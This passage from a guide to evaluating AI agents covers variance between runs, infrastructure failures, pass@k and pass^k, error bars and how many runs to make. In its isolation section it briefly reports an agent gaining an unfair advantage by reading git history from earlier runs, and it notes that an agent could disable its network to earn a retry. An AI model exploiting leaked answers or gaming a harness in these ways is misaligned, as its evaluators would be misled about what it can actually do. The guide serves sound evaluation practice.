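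The study has two main limits. All three models have open weights, and none was among the strongest available in 2026. Both scaffolds kept the entire conversation, whereas many production agents use compaction, which replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary. If the summary drops a detail in one run but keeps it in another, results could vary more, and the study couldn't measure how much.

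Evidence from closed models suggests that they vary too, by amounts that depend on the model and the tasks:

- Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, had agents speed up scientific programs. GPT-6 Astra's overall score had a standard deviation of 2.5 points over three rounds. With only 32 tasks, each one moves the score by up to three points, so a larger spread than in a 500-task test is no surprise.
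- *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) found a standard deviation of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 over three rounds of tool-use tasks.
- In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the same result in all three runs on 93% of database tasks. GPT-4o and the open model DeepSeek-3.2 did so on 78–79%.

Variation between runs is rarely spread evenly across tasks. *ContractBench* (2026) ran 25 models on 33 tasks and found that 86.6% of model–task pairs had the same result in every run. Most of the disagreement came from eight tasks, which required the agent to act before something expired or stay within a rate limit. The number of rounds a team needs to detect a given improvement depends on this spread.

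### Which parts of a run vary

A coding benchmark gives the agent many ways to reach a solution, but in office work with a small set of tools, the order of steps varies less than the details. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 tasks such as finding an email or scheduling a meeting. Each model tried each task ten times at temperature 1, which produced 1,140 transcripts. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any differences came from the model.

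Yagubyan compared every pair of runs of the same task. The sequences of tool names had an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means the same tools in the same order. On average, 69% of the arguments matched; these are the details the agent passes to a tool, such as a date or a search phrase. That share fell to 52% on deliberately vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." The final replies to the user matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

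Runs were also correct more often where the sequence of tools was more stable, with 90.2% correct where it was most stable and 61.2% where it was least stable. Argument consistency had no clear relation to success. Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign, but the evidence doesn't fully support this. The definition of a correct run already required the agent to call certain tools, so part of the link between tools and success was built in. The argument measure also counted "Alice" and "alice" as different, which mixes trivial differences with serious ones. In the airline suite, for example, a booking fails if the agent uses a different payment card, while a different search phrase may be harmless.

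Yagubyan also found that 60% of first differences arose in the first two steps, and suggests checking those steps against a reference run to catch most inconsistent behaviour. However, the hard tasks averaged only three tool calls and the easy ones about two, so differences had little opportunity to arise later. The result is therefore a weak guide to an airline agent that makes fifteen calls.

### Customers, tools and limits

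The simulated customer is usually a second language model with its own random draws, so its wording also varies between runs. If the agent asks "Which card?" in one run and "Shall I use the card on file?" in another, the customer's answers may send the two conversations in different directions. *MM-ToolSandBox* restarted both the agent and the simulated user for each round, so its 1.21 points include variation from both. To find the simulated customer's share of that variation, a team can read the failed transcripts for cases where the customer forgot an instruction or gave away information too early.

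Live tools change independently of the agent. A flight can sell out between the first round and the fifth, and a search engine can return new pages. Hydari and Iqbal recommend snapshots, simulated tools or recorded tool results. Recorded results work only while the agent makes the same calls as in the recording, so an agent that can choose its own route generally needs a simulated tool backed by a database.

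Time limits can affect scores substantially. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of all failed runs on the repaired Terminal-Bench ended because time ran out. The share was 68% for agents in the Claude Code scaffold and 18% for those in Gemini CLI. With the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex scaffold than in the benchmark's own Terminus-2. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, that gap almost closed, and the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5, so most of the apparent difference in ability was due to speed.

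A tight time limit also makes the score depend on the model provider's traffic, because slow replies use up the agent's time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that pass rates have changed with the time of day, though Anthropic has not formally measured the effect.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system had treated that amount as a hard limit and immediately shut down any environment that exceeded it, even briefly. To measure the effect of the limit, the engineers ran the same Claude model with six levels of resources, from this strict setting to no limit.

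| Resource ceiling | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Change in score from strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | Within noise |
| None | 0.5% | +6 points |

Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mainly prevented crashes. The score barely changed because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose faster than the crash rate fell. Agents could now install large software packages or run demanding test programs, which made some tasks easier. On one statistics task, some models tried to install a standard set of data-science tools and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed very little memory.

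Tasks that need less memory show a smaller effect. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten runs each, five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher ceiling, set so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. An airline agent that only calls a booking system will rarely need much memory, but the same comparison applies to any limit. If doubling the time allowance noticeably changes the pass rate, the time limit is part of what the suite measures, and the team should report it with the score.

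### Isolation and independence

Nothing from one run should carry over to the next. Anthropic found in some internal tests that Claude was gaining an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the log of code changes) from earlier runs. In the airline suite, if run 1 creates the correct reservation and the harness doesn't reset the database, run 2 can pass without doing anything.

The agent must not be able to find the answer elsewhere either. Epoch AI blocks network access and removes all git history that comes after the problem the agent has to fix, because that history includes the human solution. The runner in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) removes the answer key from each task and prevents the agent from reaching the benchmark's own code.

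Some agents carry memory from one task to the next on purpose. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of such web agents, warns that a single run is an especially incomplete measure of them because what they have learned changes during the test. For these agents, the harness should clear the memory at the start of each round rather than each run, and only whole rounds count as independent repeats.

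Runs in separate environments can still affect one another's results if they share a model provider, a server or a usage limit. *MANGO Arena* (2026) tests agents that manage a supply chain. When three models ran in parallel, one exceeded its account's limit of 20 requests per minute, and the resulting failures stopped once the test slowed its requests.

If the simulated payment tool in the example suite stops for ten minutes during round 3, all nine booking tasks running at the time may fail. That could cut the round's score by 22.5 points. A single fault that the agent didn't cause would explain all nine failures, but anyone counting them would see a widespread problem with payments. Formulas that treat the nine runs as independent evidence would also give error bars that are too narrow.

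Start times and server names in the run record help expose such clusters. Anthropic suggests running evaluations at several times of day and on several days to average out the noise. When a team compares two versions of an agent, it should alternate their rounds. If every round of the old version runs on Monday and every round of the new one on Tuesday, a slowdown on Tuesday will make the new version look worse.

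### Separating infrastructure failures from agent failures

A harness that scores every interruption as a failure counts other systems' faults against the agent. In the first round of *MANGO Arena*, 22 of the 288 calls to a DeepSeek model failed. The software treated each missing reply as an order for zero goods and recorded a rule violation. In a subtler case from *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, the service that let a robot agent see went offline, the agent correctly answered that its vision was down, and the grader failed it.

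The opposite mistake is to excuse too much. If a team reruns a task whenever the agent did badly, it is giving the agent extra attempts and keeping the best. An agent with a 67.5% chance of success would reach 89.4% with one such second chance (0.675 + 0.325 × 0.675). The team therefore needs a rule that it writes before seeing any scores, and the rule should depend on the cause of the interruption. The following version combines the practices of several benchmarks:

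| What happened | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| The environment, agent or simulated customer failed to start | Reruns without a score |
| The model provider or a simulated tool stopped responding | Marks the run inconclusive, whatever its grade, and reruns |
| The grader crashed | Grades the saved record again |
| The agent reached a stated limit on time, tokens or memory | Grades the state it left |
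| The agent crashed, made invalid tool calls or damaged its environment | Scores the run; zero if no grader can run |
| The provider's safety system stopped the agent | Scores a failure and reports it separately |

A run affected by an outage should be rerun whatever its grade. Some runs may still pass during an outage, and a team that keeps those passes while rerunning the failures will raise the score. The robot researchers apply this rule to every run with a connection error in the vision service. A team that wants to know how its agent copes with an outage should write a task that simulates one, so that every run meets the same fault.

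*InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents that repair computer systems, retries a run that fails before the agent starts work, but counts every run once the agent has started. An agent therefore can't earn a retry by disabling its own network connection. This rule works well when the harness controls the environment, but it is too strict for an airline agent that depends on a remote model provider, which may fail halfway through a conversation.

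Failures caused by resource limits are the hardest to classify. Anthropic counted environments that ran out of memory as infrastructure errors, while Liu and colleagues count them as failures by the agent. Setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate ceiling largely resolves this, because a crash below the ceiling can be attributed to the harness and one above it to the agent. A model can also use all its tokens on hidden reasoning and never answer, as DeepSeek did in seven later calls in *MANGO Arena*. *MANGO Arena* reports such calls separately from the agent's decisions, but *From Evidence to Action* (2026) scores an agent that exhausts its budget as unsuccessful. Counting these calls as failures makes more sense for a deployed agent, since the customer still gets no answer.

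A run that times out shouldn't automatically count as a failure. Buchanan and colleagues graded the state that agents left behind, and 11.8% of the timed-out runs they graded had passed. For example, an agent may book the right flight and then run out of time while writing its summary. But if the record shows that the model provider stalled, the run belongs in the inconclusive row. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) sets the threshold at 90 seconds and checks for infrastructure faults before agent faults, so two people applying its rule should classify a run the same way.

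How to score a run that a safety system stops depends on what the score is for. In *Accelerate Bench*, the provider's safety system halted three of Claude Opus 5.5's 32 runs. Liu and colleagues counted these as zeros, so the overall score was 59.4%, compared with 65.6% on the other 29 tasks. A team choosing an agent to deploy needs the lower figure, because the same system would stop the agent in use.

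Reruns also need a limit. Two per run is reasonable, and a run that still fails after that should stay unscored. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes how Inspect keeps the original error in the record when it retries, and warns that retrying may cause distribution shift. The harness should restart the whole run from a clean environment. Repeating only the last tool call could charge a card twice, so *From Evidence to Action* rules out automatically repeating any action with consequences.

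### How excluded runs can bias the result

Leaving out unscored runs biases the pass rate if those runs would have passed less often than the others. This is often the case, because long and difficult tasks make more calls, so they are more likely to hit an outage. Excluding their runs makes the remaining suite easier. It can also distort a comparison between agents, since a slow agent loses more runs than a fast one.

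In Anthropic's memory test, 5.8% of runs crashed under the strict ceiling, and most of these would have failed anyway. At that crash rate, leaving out the crashes would raise an agent's reported pass rate from 60% to 63.7% (60 ÷ 94.2) with no change in the agent.

A team can bound the possible error by scoring the missing runs both ways. Suppose that ten of the 65 failed runs in the example suite are inconclusive and can't be rerun. The pass rate is 71.1% (135 of 190) if they are left out, 67.5% if they all count as failures, and 72.5% if they all count as passes. If a decision would be the same at both ends of that range, the exclusions don't affect it; otherwise, the team needs to repair the harness before it draws a conclusion.

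The same method works for whole tasks. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they don't run reliably on its systems. At worst, a model that solves every other task and none of these would score 3.2 points too high. The likely error is far smaller, because earlier agents had solved 11 of the 16 at least once. For GPT-5 Mini, the exclusion would change the score by 0.1 points.

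Exclusions can also change how much each task counts. If the harness loses four of the five runs of a hard task, that task supplies one run out of 196 instead of five out of 200. Averaging the pass rates of the 40 tasks, rather than pooling all runs, keeps the tasks' weights equal. A task with no scored runs still drops out of the average, so the report should name it.

Every report of a score should therefore include coverage, the number of scored runs divided by the number planned. *From Evidence to Action* had 100% coverage in its main test and 99.47% in its additional ones, where 11 of 2,073 runs remained unscored. Gaps that small can hardly affect a conclusion. But Buchanan and colleagues had to filter out roughly 27% of runs as infrastructure failures when they analysed why agents fail. If a team could not rerun that many, the lowest and highest possible pass rates would be about 27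 percentage points apart.

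## Calculating success rates, error bars and the number of runs

The 200 scored runs from the example suite give an average success rate of 67.5%, but other definitions of success give 45% and 85% for the same runs. The error bar on the average can be 2.2 or 6.0 percentage points, depending on what the team wants to know.

### Pass rate, pass@k and pass^k

If a team runs each task m times and the agent passes c of a task's runs, that task's pass rate is c/m. The suite's pass rate is the average over its tasks. Many papers call this pass@1.

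*pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds. Bjarnason and colleagues trace it to research on code generation by Kulal and colleagues in 2019 and Chen and colleagues in 2021. *pass^k* is the probability that all k runs succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced it with τ-bench in 2024 because a customer-service agent has to handle the same request properly every time, however the customer words it.

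Both have an estimator that works by counting. Imagine choosing k of the m recorded runs at random. There are C(m, k) possible choices, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from m. Of these, C(m − c, k) contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only passes. For one task, therefore:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

The suite's figure is the average of these values over all tasks. Chen and colleagues introduced the estimator for pass@k, and Yao and colleagues the one for pass^k. In the example suite, five runs contain ten possible sets of three:

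| Passes in five runs | Tasks | pass@3 for each | pass^3 for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Suite average | 40 | 81.3% | 52.0% |

At k = 5 there is only one set to choose, so the calculation is simpler. The agent passed 34 tasks at least once, so pass@5 is 85%. It passed 18 tasks every time, so pass^5 is 45%.

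The estimators need real repeated runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) gives an example in which software counts the unit tests of a single submission as separate attempts. One hypothetical agent passes 4 of 10 tests and another passes 2 of 5. Both pass 40% of their tests, but the formula gives them pass@5 scores of 97.6% and 100%, respectively, even though each made only one attempt.

The number of runs also limits how large k can be in pass^k. Estimating pass^20 from five runs requires an assumption about how the agent would behave in the other fifteen. An agent with a true success rate of 95% on a task passes five runs in a row 77% of the time, but twenty in a row only 36%.

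### Which measure a product needs

Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that must be consistent. Pass@k suits a coding agent that can try five repairs and keep the one that passes the tests. The tests have to be good enough to identify the working repair. If a person has to check each attempt instead, reviewing four bad ones takes significant time.

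Brooker (2026) calls pass@k "exponentially forgiving" because a fairly low k is usually enough to make any agent look good. For example, rolling a six with a fair die has a pass@1 of 17% and a pass@10 of 84%. Brooker accepts the measure for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no person in the loop, where each extra attempt adds a little cost and greatly reduces the chance of failure.

An airline customer usually gets one attempt, so the pass rate measures that customer's chance of success. Yao and colleagues kept it as their main measure for comparing agents. The airline receives the same kind of request many times, and pass^k measures how likely the agent is to handle all of k such requests correctly. A team that runs the airline agent should report the pass rate and pass^5, and has little use for pass@5 except in diagnosis.

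Pass@k can show what kind of improvement a change has made. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on about 500 business tasks. The pass rate rose in all five business areas, by 3.9 to 14.5 points, but the differences in pass@5 and pass@20 were too small to distinguish from zero. The training had mostly made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve sometimes, and there was little sign that it could solve new ones.

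### Why the average can't be raised to the power k

The example suite has a pass^5 of 45% and a pass@5 of 85%. Calculating them from the overall success rate of 67.5% gives 14% for pass^5 (0.675⁵) and 99.6% for pass@5 (1 − 0.325⁵). These figures are wrong because they assume that every task has a 67.5% chance of success, when the agent passed 18 tasks every time and never passed six. The pass^5 figure is too low because the agent keeps passing the reliable tasks however often it repeats them, and the pass@5 figure is too high because repeated attempts don't help with tasks that the agent can't do.

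Real agents show gaps of the same size. Bjarnason and colleagues measured an average pass rate of 63.5% for Devstral-2 in the nano-agent scaffold. Calculating from that average alone would give a pass^5 of 10% and a pass@5 of 99%, but the measured values were 49.1% and 76.2%.

Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that has a 75% success rate per run, so the probability that three runs all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. This calculation is correct for one task, or for a suite where every task has the same rate, but readers can easily misapply it to a suite average. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) cites "empirical testing" for an agent with a pass@3 of 97% and a pass^3 of about 34%. A 70% success rate on every task would give the same values (1 − 0.3³ and 0.7³), so they were almost certainly calculated rather than measured.

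A milder error is to raise each task's own pass rate to the power k and then average the results. Microsoft's *Scoring Functions*, the documentation for an evaluation tool, gives this formula for pass^k, although it uses the counting estimator for pass@k. Averaging task by task avoids the large error above, but Milletarì and Kundu show that the result is still too high on average, because the calculation can in effect count the same successful run more than once. On the example suite, this method gives 55.4% instead of 52.0% for pass^3, and 50.8% instead of 45% for pass^5.

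### Two questions about the same runs

A team may want to know how well the agent does on these 40 tasks, and may also want to know how well it would do on similar ones. The best estimate is 67.5% for both, but the uncertainty is very different.

If a success rate describes only the 40 tasks in the suite, its only uncertainty comes from chance differences between runs, and enough runs would remove it. If it is meant to describe similar tasks as well, it is also uncertain because it depends on which 40 tasks happened to be in the suite. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares the first case to a driving test with published questions, where only those questions matter. A suite of past bugs that must never return is another example. A claim about how the agent will serve next month's customers falls under the second case, because it concerns tasks outside the suite.

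Much current practice follows *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The error on the average score then has two parts, which can be derived in a few steps.

Let task i have a true success probability pᵢ. Over m runs, the observed pass rate differs from pᵢ by chance, with a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/m. Let W, the mean within-task variance, be the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the tasks. Let B, the between-task variance, be the variance of pᵢ from one task to another. If someone picks a task at random and runs it m times, the observed pass rate varies both because tasks differ and because runs differ. The two variances add up to B + W/m. Averaging over n independently chosen tasks divides this by n:

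Var = (B + W/m) / n

The *standard error* is the square root of this variance, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

In the example suite, the 40 observed pass rates (eighteen of 1, six of 0.8 and so on) have a variance of 0.145, which estimates B + W/5. Averaging (c/m)(1 − c/m) over the tasks and multiplying by m/(m − 1) to correct for the small number of runs gives W = 0.0975. Subtracting W/5 from 0.145 leaves B = 0.1255.

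| What the error bar is for | Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| These 40 tasks | √(0.0975 / 200) | 2.2 points | 63.2–71.8% |
| Tasks like these | √(0.145 / 40) | 6.0 points | 55.7–79.3% |
| Neither (200 runs treated as independent) | √(0.675 × 0.325 / 200) | 3.3 points | – |

Most software will produce the 3.3-point figure when given a column of 200 passes and fails. That figure would be right for 200 different tasks with one run each. Here it is too wide for the success rate on these 40 tasks and much too narrow for the success rate on similar tasks in general. Miller warns against pooling runs this way because five answers to the same question don't count as answers to five independent questions.

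Pooling runs from different tasks understates the uncertainty more as the number of runs per task grows. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and got a standard error of 7.3 points with runs grouped by task, but 2.5 points with runs pooled. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give the pooled formula in their advice on confidence intervals and the two-part formula a few pages later. They don't use the pooled formula for their own results. For 53 questions with 64 runs each, they report an interval of 8.7 points either side of the average, whereas pooling would have given about 1.4.

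A team that wants the error for tasks like these doesn't need to separate B from W. Miller's method calculates one pass rate per task and takes the standard error of those 40 rates. It also works for pass@k and pass^k, because they are averages over tasks too. On the example suite, the standard errors are 5.7 points for pass@5 and 8.0 points for pass^5.

Separating B from W shows how much adding runs or tasks would reduce the standard error. Doubling the runs to ten per task would lower it only from 6.0 to 5.8 points, and even unlimited runs would leave it at 5.6. Doubling the tasks to 80, with five runs each, would lower it to 4.3.

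### What the interval assumes

The 6.0-point error assumes that the 40 tasks are independent draws from the requests the agent will face. A suite built from the worst complaints breaks this assumption, and the formula can't measure the resulting bias. Neither error bar accounts for grader mistakes, which need a separate correction.

Tasks may also be related. If an engineer wrote four versions of each of ten support tickets, the suite has 40 tasks but only ten independent samples of what customers ask. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for every pair of related tasks whose scores rise or fall together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. In the worst case for the example suite, the four versions of each ticket would always score alike, and the standard error would be √(0.145/10),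 or 12 points.

### Intraclass correlation

Mustahsan and colleagues propose reporting how much of the variation comes from differences between tasks. The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) is

ICC = B / (B + W)

An ICC near 1 means that each task nearly always passes or nearly always fails, while an ICC near 0 means that knowing the task barely helps predict whether a run will pass. The example suite has an ICC of 0.56.

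Mustahsan and colleagues measured the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) on GAIA and FRAMES, two sets of questions that require search and reasoning, mostly with 64 runs per question. On the hardest level of GAIA, GPT-4o with search scored 6.6% with an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 with search scored 44.2% with an ICC of 0.63. They conclude that GPT-5 was more consistent as well as more capable, and they recommend trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC also improves.

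Their numbers don't support that reading, because GPT-5's results varied more from run to run. The between-task variances they report, 0.019 and 0.160, imply within-task variances of about 0.044 for GPT-4o and 0.094 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ICC was higher because it could do some of the questions and not others, while GPT-4o failed nearly all of them. A consistent agent can also have a low ICC. If an agent passes every task 95% of the time, its ICC is 0. The ICC is useful for planning how many runs to make, but W is the better measure of an agent's consistency. Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend reporting W.

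Their ICC estimates fell as they added runs. For GPT-4o on the easiest level, the estimate fell from 0.65 with two runs to 0.56 with 64. Much of this decrease comes from the formula, which uses the variance of the observed pass rates as B without subtracting W/m. On the example suite, that omission would raise the ICC from 0.56 to 0.60.

### How many rounds to detect a difference

A team that changes its agent usually reruns the same tasks, so the relevant error is the one for fixed tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues give a formula for the number of rounds each version needs:

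r = 2 × ((z_α/2 + z_β) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the score between identical rounds, and Δ is the smallest difference the team wants to detect. The z values come from the normal distribution. The usual choices are 1.96, which gives a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ.

The formula comes from the standard error of the difference between two averages. Each average of r rounds has variance σ²/r, so their difference has a standard error of σ√(2/r). The true difference Δ must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 of these standard errors for the test to detect it 80% of the time. Solving Δ = 2.80 × σ√(2/r) for r gives the formula.

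With σ = 1.5 points, the median in their measurements, detecting a 2-point difference takes 2 × (2.80 × 1.5/2)² = 8.8, or about nine rounds per agent. Halving the difference quadruples the number of rounds, so detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 per agent.

Those figures are for a benchmark of 500 tasks, and a small suite has a larger spread between rounds. If runs are independent, σ is √(W/n). For the example suite, this is √(0.0975/40), or 4.9 points.

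| Difference to detect | Rounds per agent, σ = 1.5 points | Rounds per agent, σ = 4.9 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 | 4 |
| 5 points | 2 | 16 |
| 2 points | 9 | 96 |
| 1 point | 36 | 383 |

With five rounds of each version of the airline agent, a team can reliably detect a difference of about 9 points, which is often enough early in development. Confirming a 2-point gain would take 7,680 runs in total across both versions, so a team would do better to look at the tasks the change was meant to fix.

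The formula assumes σ is known, so the smallest numbers in the table are optimistic. A single round per agent gives no estimate of σ. With five rounds, a team can check σ by comparing the spread of its five scores with the 4.9 points the task-level calculation predicts. A much larger spread suggests that something, such as an outage, affected many runs in the same round.

### What a few runs show about one task

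If an agent's true failure rate on a task is q, the chance that it passes five runs out of five is (1 − q)⁵. That chance falls to 5% when q is about 45%, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. Five passes out of five therefore put the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 45%. At that confidence level, they rule out an agent that fails most of the time, but not one that fails two runs in five.

| Runs, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate |
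|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Milletarì and Kundu point out that the usual formula, p(1 − p)/m, gives a standard error of exactly zero when the observed rate is 0 or 1, as it is for 24 of the 40 tasks in the example suite. The average W over the whole suite is still sound because tasks with mixed results compensate for the zeros, but an error bar on any one of those 24 tasks would be meaningless.

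It is also wrong to count the 18 perfect tasks as 90 runs without a failure. The team picked those tasks because they had no failures, so the lack of failures in those runs is not evidence of a low failure rate. If the team runs the same 18 tasks five more times each and sees no failures, the 90 new runs are fair evidence and put an upper bound of 3.3% on the average failure rate of those tasks.

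### Small suites

The 1.96 in a standard interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent values follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argued in a 2025 position paper against relying on the theorem for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, because the intervals can be too narrow. Their argument applies to the example suite, which has 40 data points.

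A common alternative is the *bootstrap*, which estimates the error by drawing new samples from the data. It must draw whole tasks, keeping all the runs of each. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) uses it to compare two agents on tests that include τ²-bench, where each task has three runs. Each sample has as many tasks as the suite, drawn with replacement, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. The procedure recalculates the result for each of 10,000 samples, and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of those results form the interval. If tasks are related, it would draw whole groups of them instead.

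On the example suite, this bootstrap gives a standard error of about 5.9 points, almost the same as the formula. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages. It also doesn't really solve the small-sample problem, because it can only redraw tasks already in the suite. If an agent passed all 40 tasks in every run, each redrawn suite would also score 100% and the interval would have zero width.

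Bayesian intervals avoid this. They start from a *prior*, a distribution of the success rates considered plausible before the test, and update it with the results. With a uniform prior, in which all rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely, c passes in m runs give a beta distribution with parameters c + 1 and m − c + 1. After five passes in five runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 39%, a little below the 45% from the exact calculation. For the agent that passed all five runs on each of 40 tasks, the same method gives 95% confidence that it would do so on at least 93% of similar tasks.

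The prior can affect the estimate a lot when there are only five runs per task. Giving each of the 40 tasks its own uniform prior would lower the example suite's average from 67.5% to 62.5%, because a uniform prior adds one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to each task. Real suites have many tasks with success rates near 0 and 1, so a uniform prior describes them poorly.

A prior fitted to the whole suite is better. Wang found that a beta distribution describes the spread of success rates across questions well. For the example suite, a beta distribution with parameters of about 0.5 and 0.24 matches the mean and between-task variance, and puts most of its weight near 0 and 1. With this prior, the suite average stays at 67.5%. A task with five passes has an expected success rate of 96%, and one with no passes has an expected rate of 9%. These figures are sensible for deciding which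 tasks to examine, but they depend on each task resembling the others. For a single task where failure would be costly, the 45% bound is safer because it doesn't depend on that resemblance.

Milletarì and Kundu cite a fuller Bayesian treatment by Hariri and colleagues (2026), which ranks models by estimated success probability, with intervals, instead of by pass@k. But no method can get much information from a small suite, so if the interval is too wide to support the decision, the team needs more tasks.

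### Splitting a fixed budget between tasks and runs

Suppose a team can afford 200 runs. Since n × m is then fixed at 200, the variance becomes

Var = B/n + W/200

Only the first term depends on how the team splits the runs. As Mustahsan and colleagues conclude from the same formula, the best choice for estimating performance on similar tasks is as many tasks as possible with as few runs as possible. With the example suite's values of B and W, the standard errors would be:

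| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error for tasks like these |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 8.2 points |
| 40 | 5 | 6.0 points |
| 100 | 2 | 4.2 points |
| 200 | 1 | 3.3 points |

Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, tested the principle on agents that search for documents and answer questions from them. They compared two search strategies in three ways, each using about 34 million tokens. The standard error of the difference between the strategies was 1.03 points with 446 questions and two searches per question, 1.18 with 298 questions and three searches, and 1.54 with 174 questions, two searches and five answers from each set of documents. Using more questions gave the most precise result per token, but the advantage over repeated answers was no longer clear when they measured cost in dollars. They tested only one comparison and one family of models.

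Lowering the temperature doesn't avoid the trade-off. Ning and colleagues found that temperature 0 cut disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4%, but the standard error hardly changed (2.38 points, compared with 2.36). Miller had predicted something like this. If a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, at temperature 0 it may always get the first right and the second wrong. The variation between runs then becomes variation between tasks, which more runs can't reduce.

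One run per task, however, gives no estimate of W or pass^k and can't separate consistent failures from occasional ones. Two runs can also be too few. When Ning and colleagues increased the searches per question from two to five on the same 48 questions, the estimated share of variance due to differences between questions fell from 69.5% to 31.6%. A team that plans its budget from a two-run pilot could get this share badly wrong.

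New tasks also cost more than new runs, because someone has to write and check them. If adding a task costs a and each run costs r, a given amount of money buys the most precision when the product of variance and cost, (B + W/m)(a + mr), is smallest. Ning and colleagues use the same approach for searches and answers. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives

m = √((W/B) × (a/r))

For the example suite, W/B is 0.78. The best number of runs per task is about four if a new task costs as much as 20 runs, and about nine if it costs as much as 100. A team will normally use a task in many evaluations, so it should divide the cost of writing the task among them, which lowers the best number of runs. Five runs per task is a reasonable default for a private suite, and any remaining money should usually go to new tasks.

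New tasks need to test something the existing ones don't. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed public benchmark results with fewer tasks to see when comparisons between agents could still be settled. This depended on the decision rule and on which tasks remained. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software-repair tasks, 75% of the tasks settled enough comparisons when the subset included at least one task from every code repository, but not when tasks were sampled in proportion to repository size. Adding a few requests each about baggage, delays and name changes would improve the airline suite more than adding twenty refund requests.

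Repeated runs help much more when comparing two versions of an agent than when estimating a single score. The same tasks tend to be hard for both versions, so most of the between-task variance cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, and noise between runs makes up more of what remains. Wang found that this noise was typically the larger part when comparing models on the same questions. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

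A team can also give some tasks more runs than others. Jerzy Neyman's rule allocates runs in proportion to each task's standard deviation, √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), so tasks with uncertain outcomes get the most. The true standard deviations are unknown, so *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) starts with a few pilot runs of every task and uses the results to allocate the rest. This reduces the error only for the fixed set of tasks. The team must average by task instead of pooling the runs, and must decide before the evaluation how much weight the pilot will have, or the estimate may be biased. It should also keep some runs for tasks whose pilot runs all had the same result, since five passes in five are compatible with a 45% failure rate.

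Splitting runs evenly across scenarios is wasteful if the aim is to find serious failures. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji, 2026) directs runs towards scenarios where failure would do the most harm, such as irreversible payments, and updates the choice as results arrive. With 50 runs, this method found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a perfect choice of scenarios could have found, compared with 25% for an even split. The advantage shrank as the number of runs grew. The failure rate among runs chosen this way does not measure the agent's overall pass rate, so a team that uses both methods should keep the two sets of runs separate.

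## Writing the judge

Anthropic advises teams to use LLM judges only for what deterministic graders can't check. In the example suite, code grades the final database and the identity check, so the team needs a judge mainly to grade what the agent told the customer.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested both kinds of grader on a simulated support desk. Mohammadi used a scripted agent that handled refund requests correctly, then inserted one fault at a time into copies of its runs. A checker with eight written rules caught every fault of four types, such as a refund issued without an eligibility check. It caught none of the invented promises in replies, because no rule checked the text of the replies. It also missed runs in which the agent looked up the order twice and never read the policy. A ninth rule, on the required sequence of calls, caught all 50 of those, but it also flagged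 27 of 47 runs by an actual agent that had passed the first eight rules.

### Turning "good customer service" into criteria

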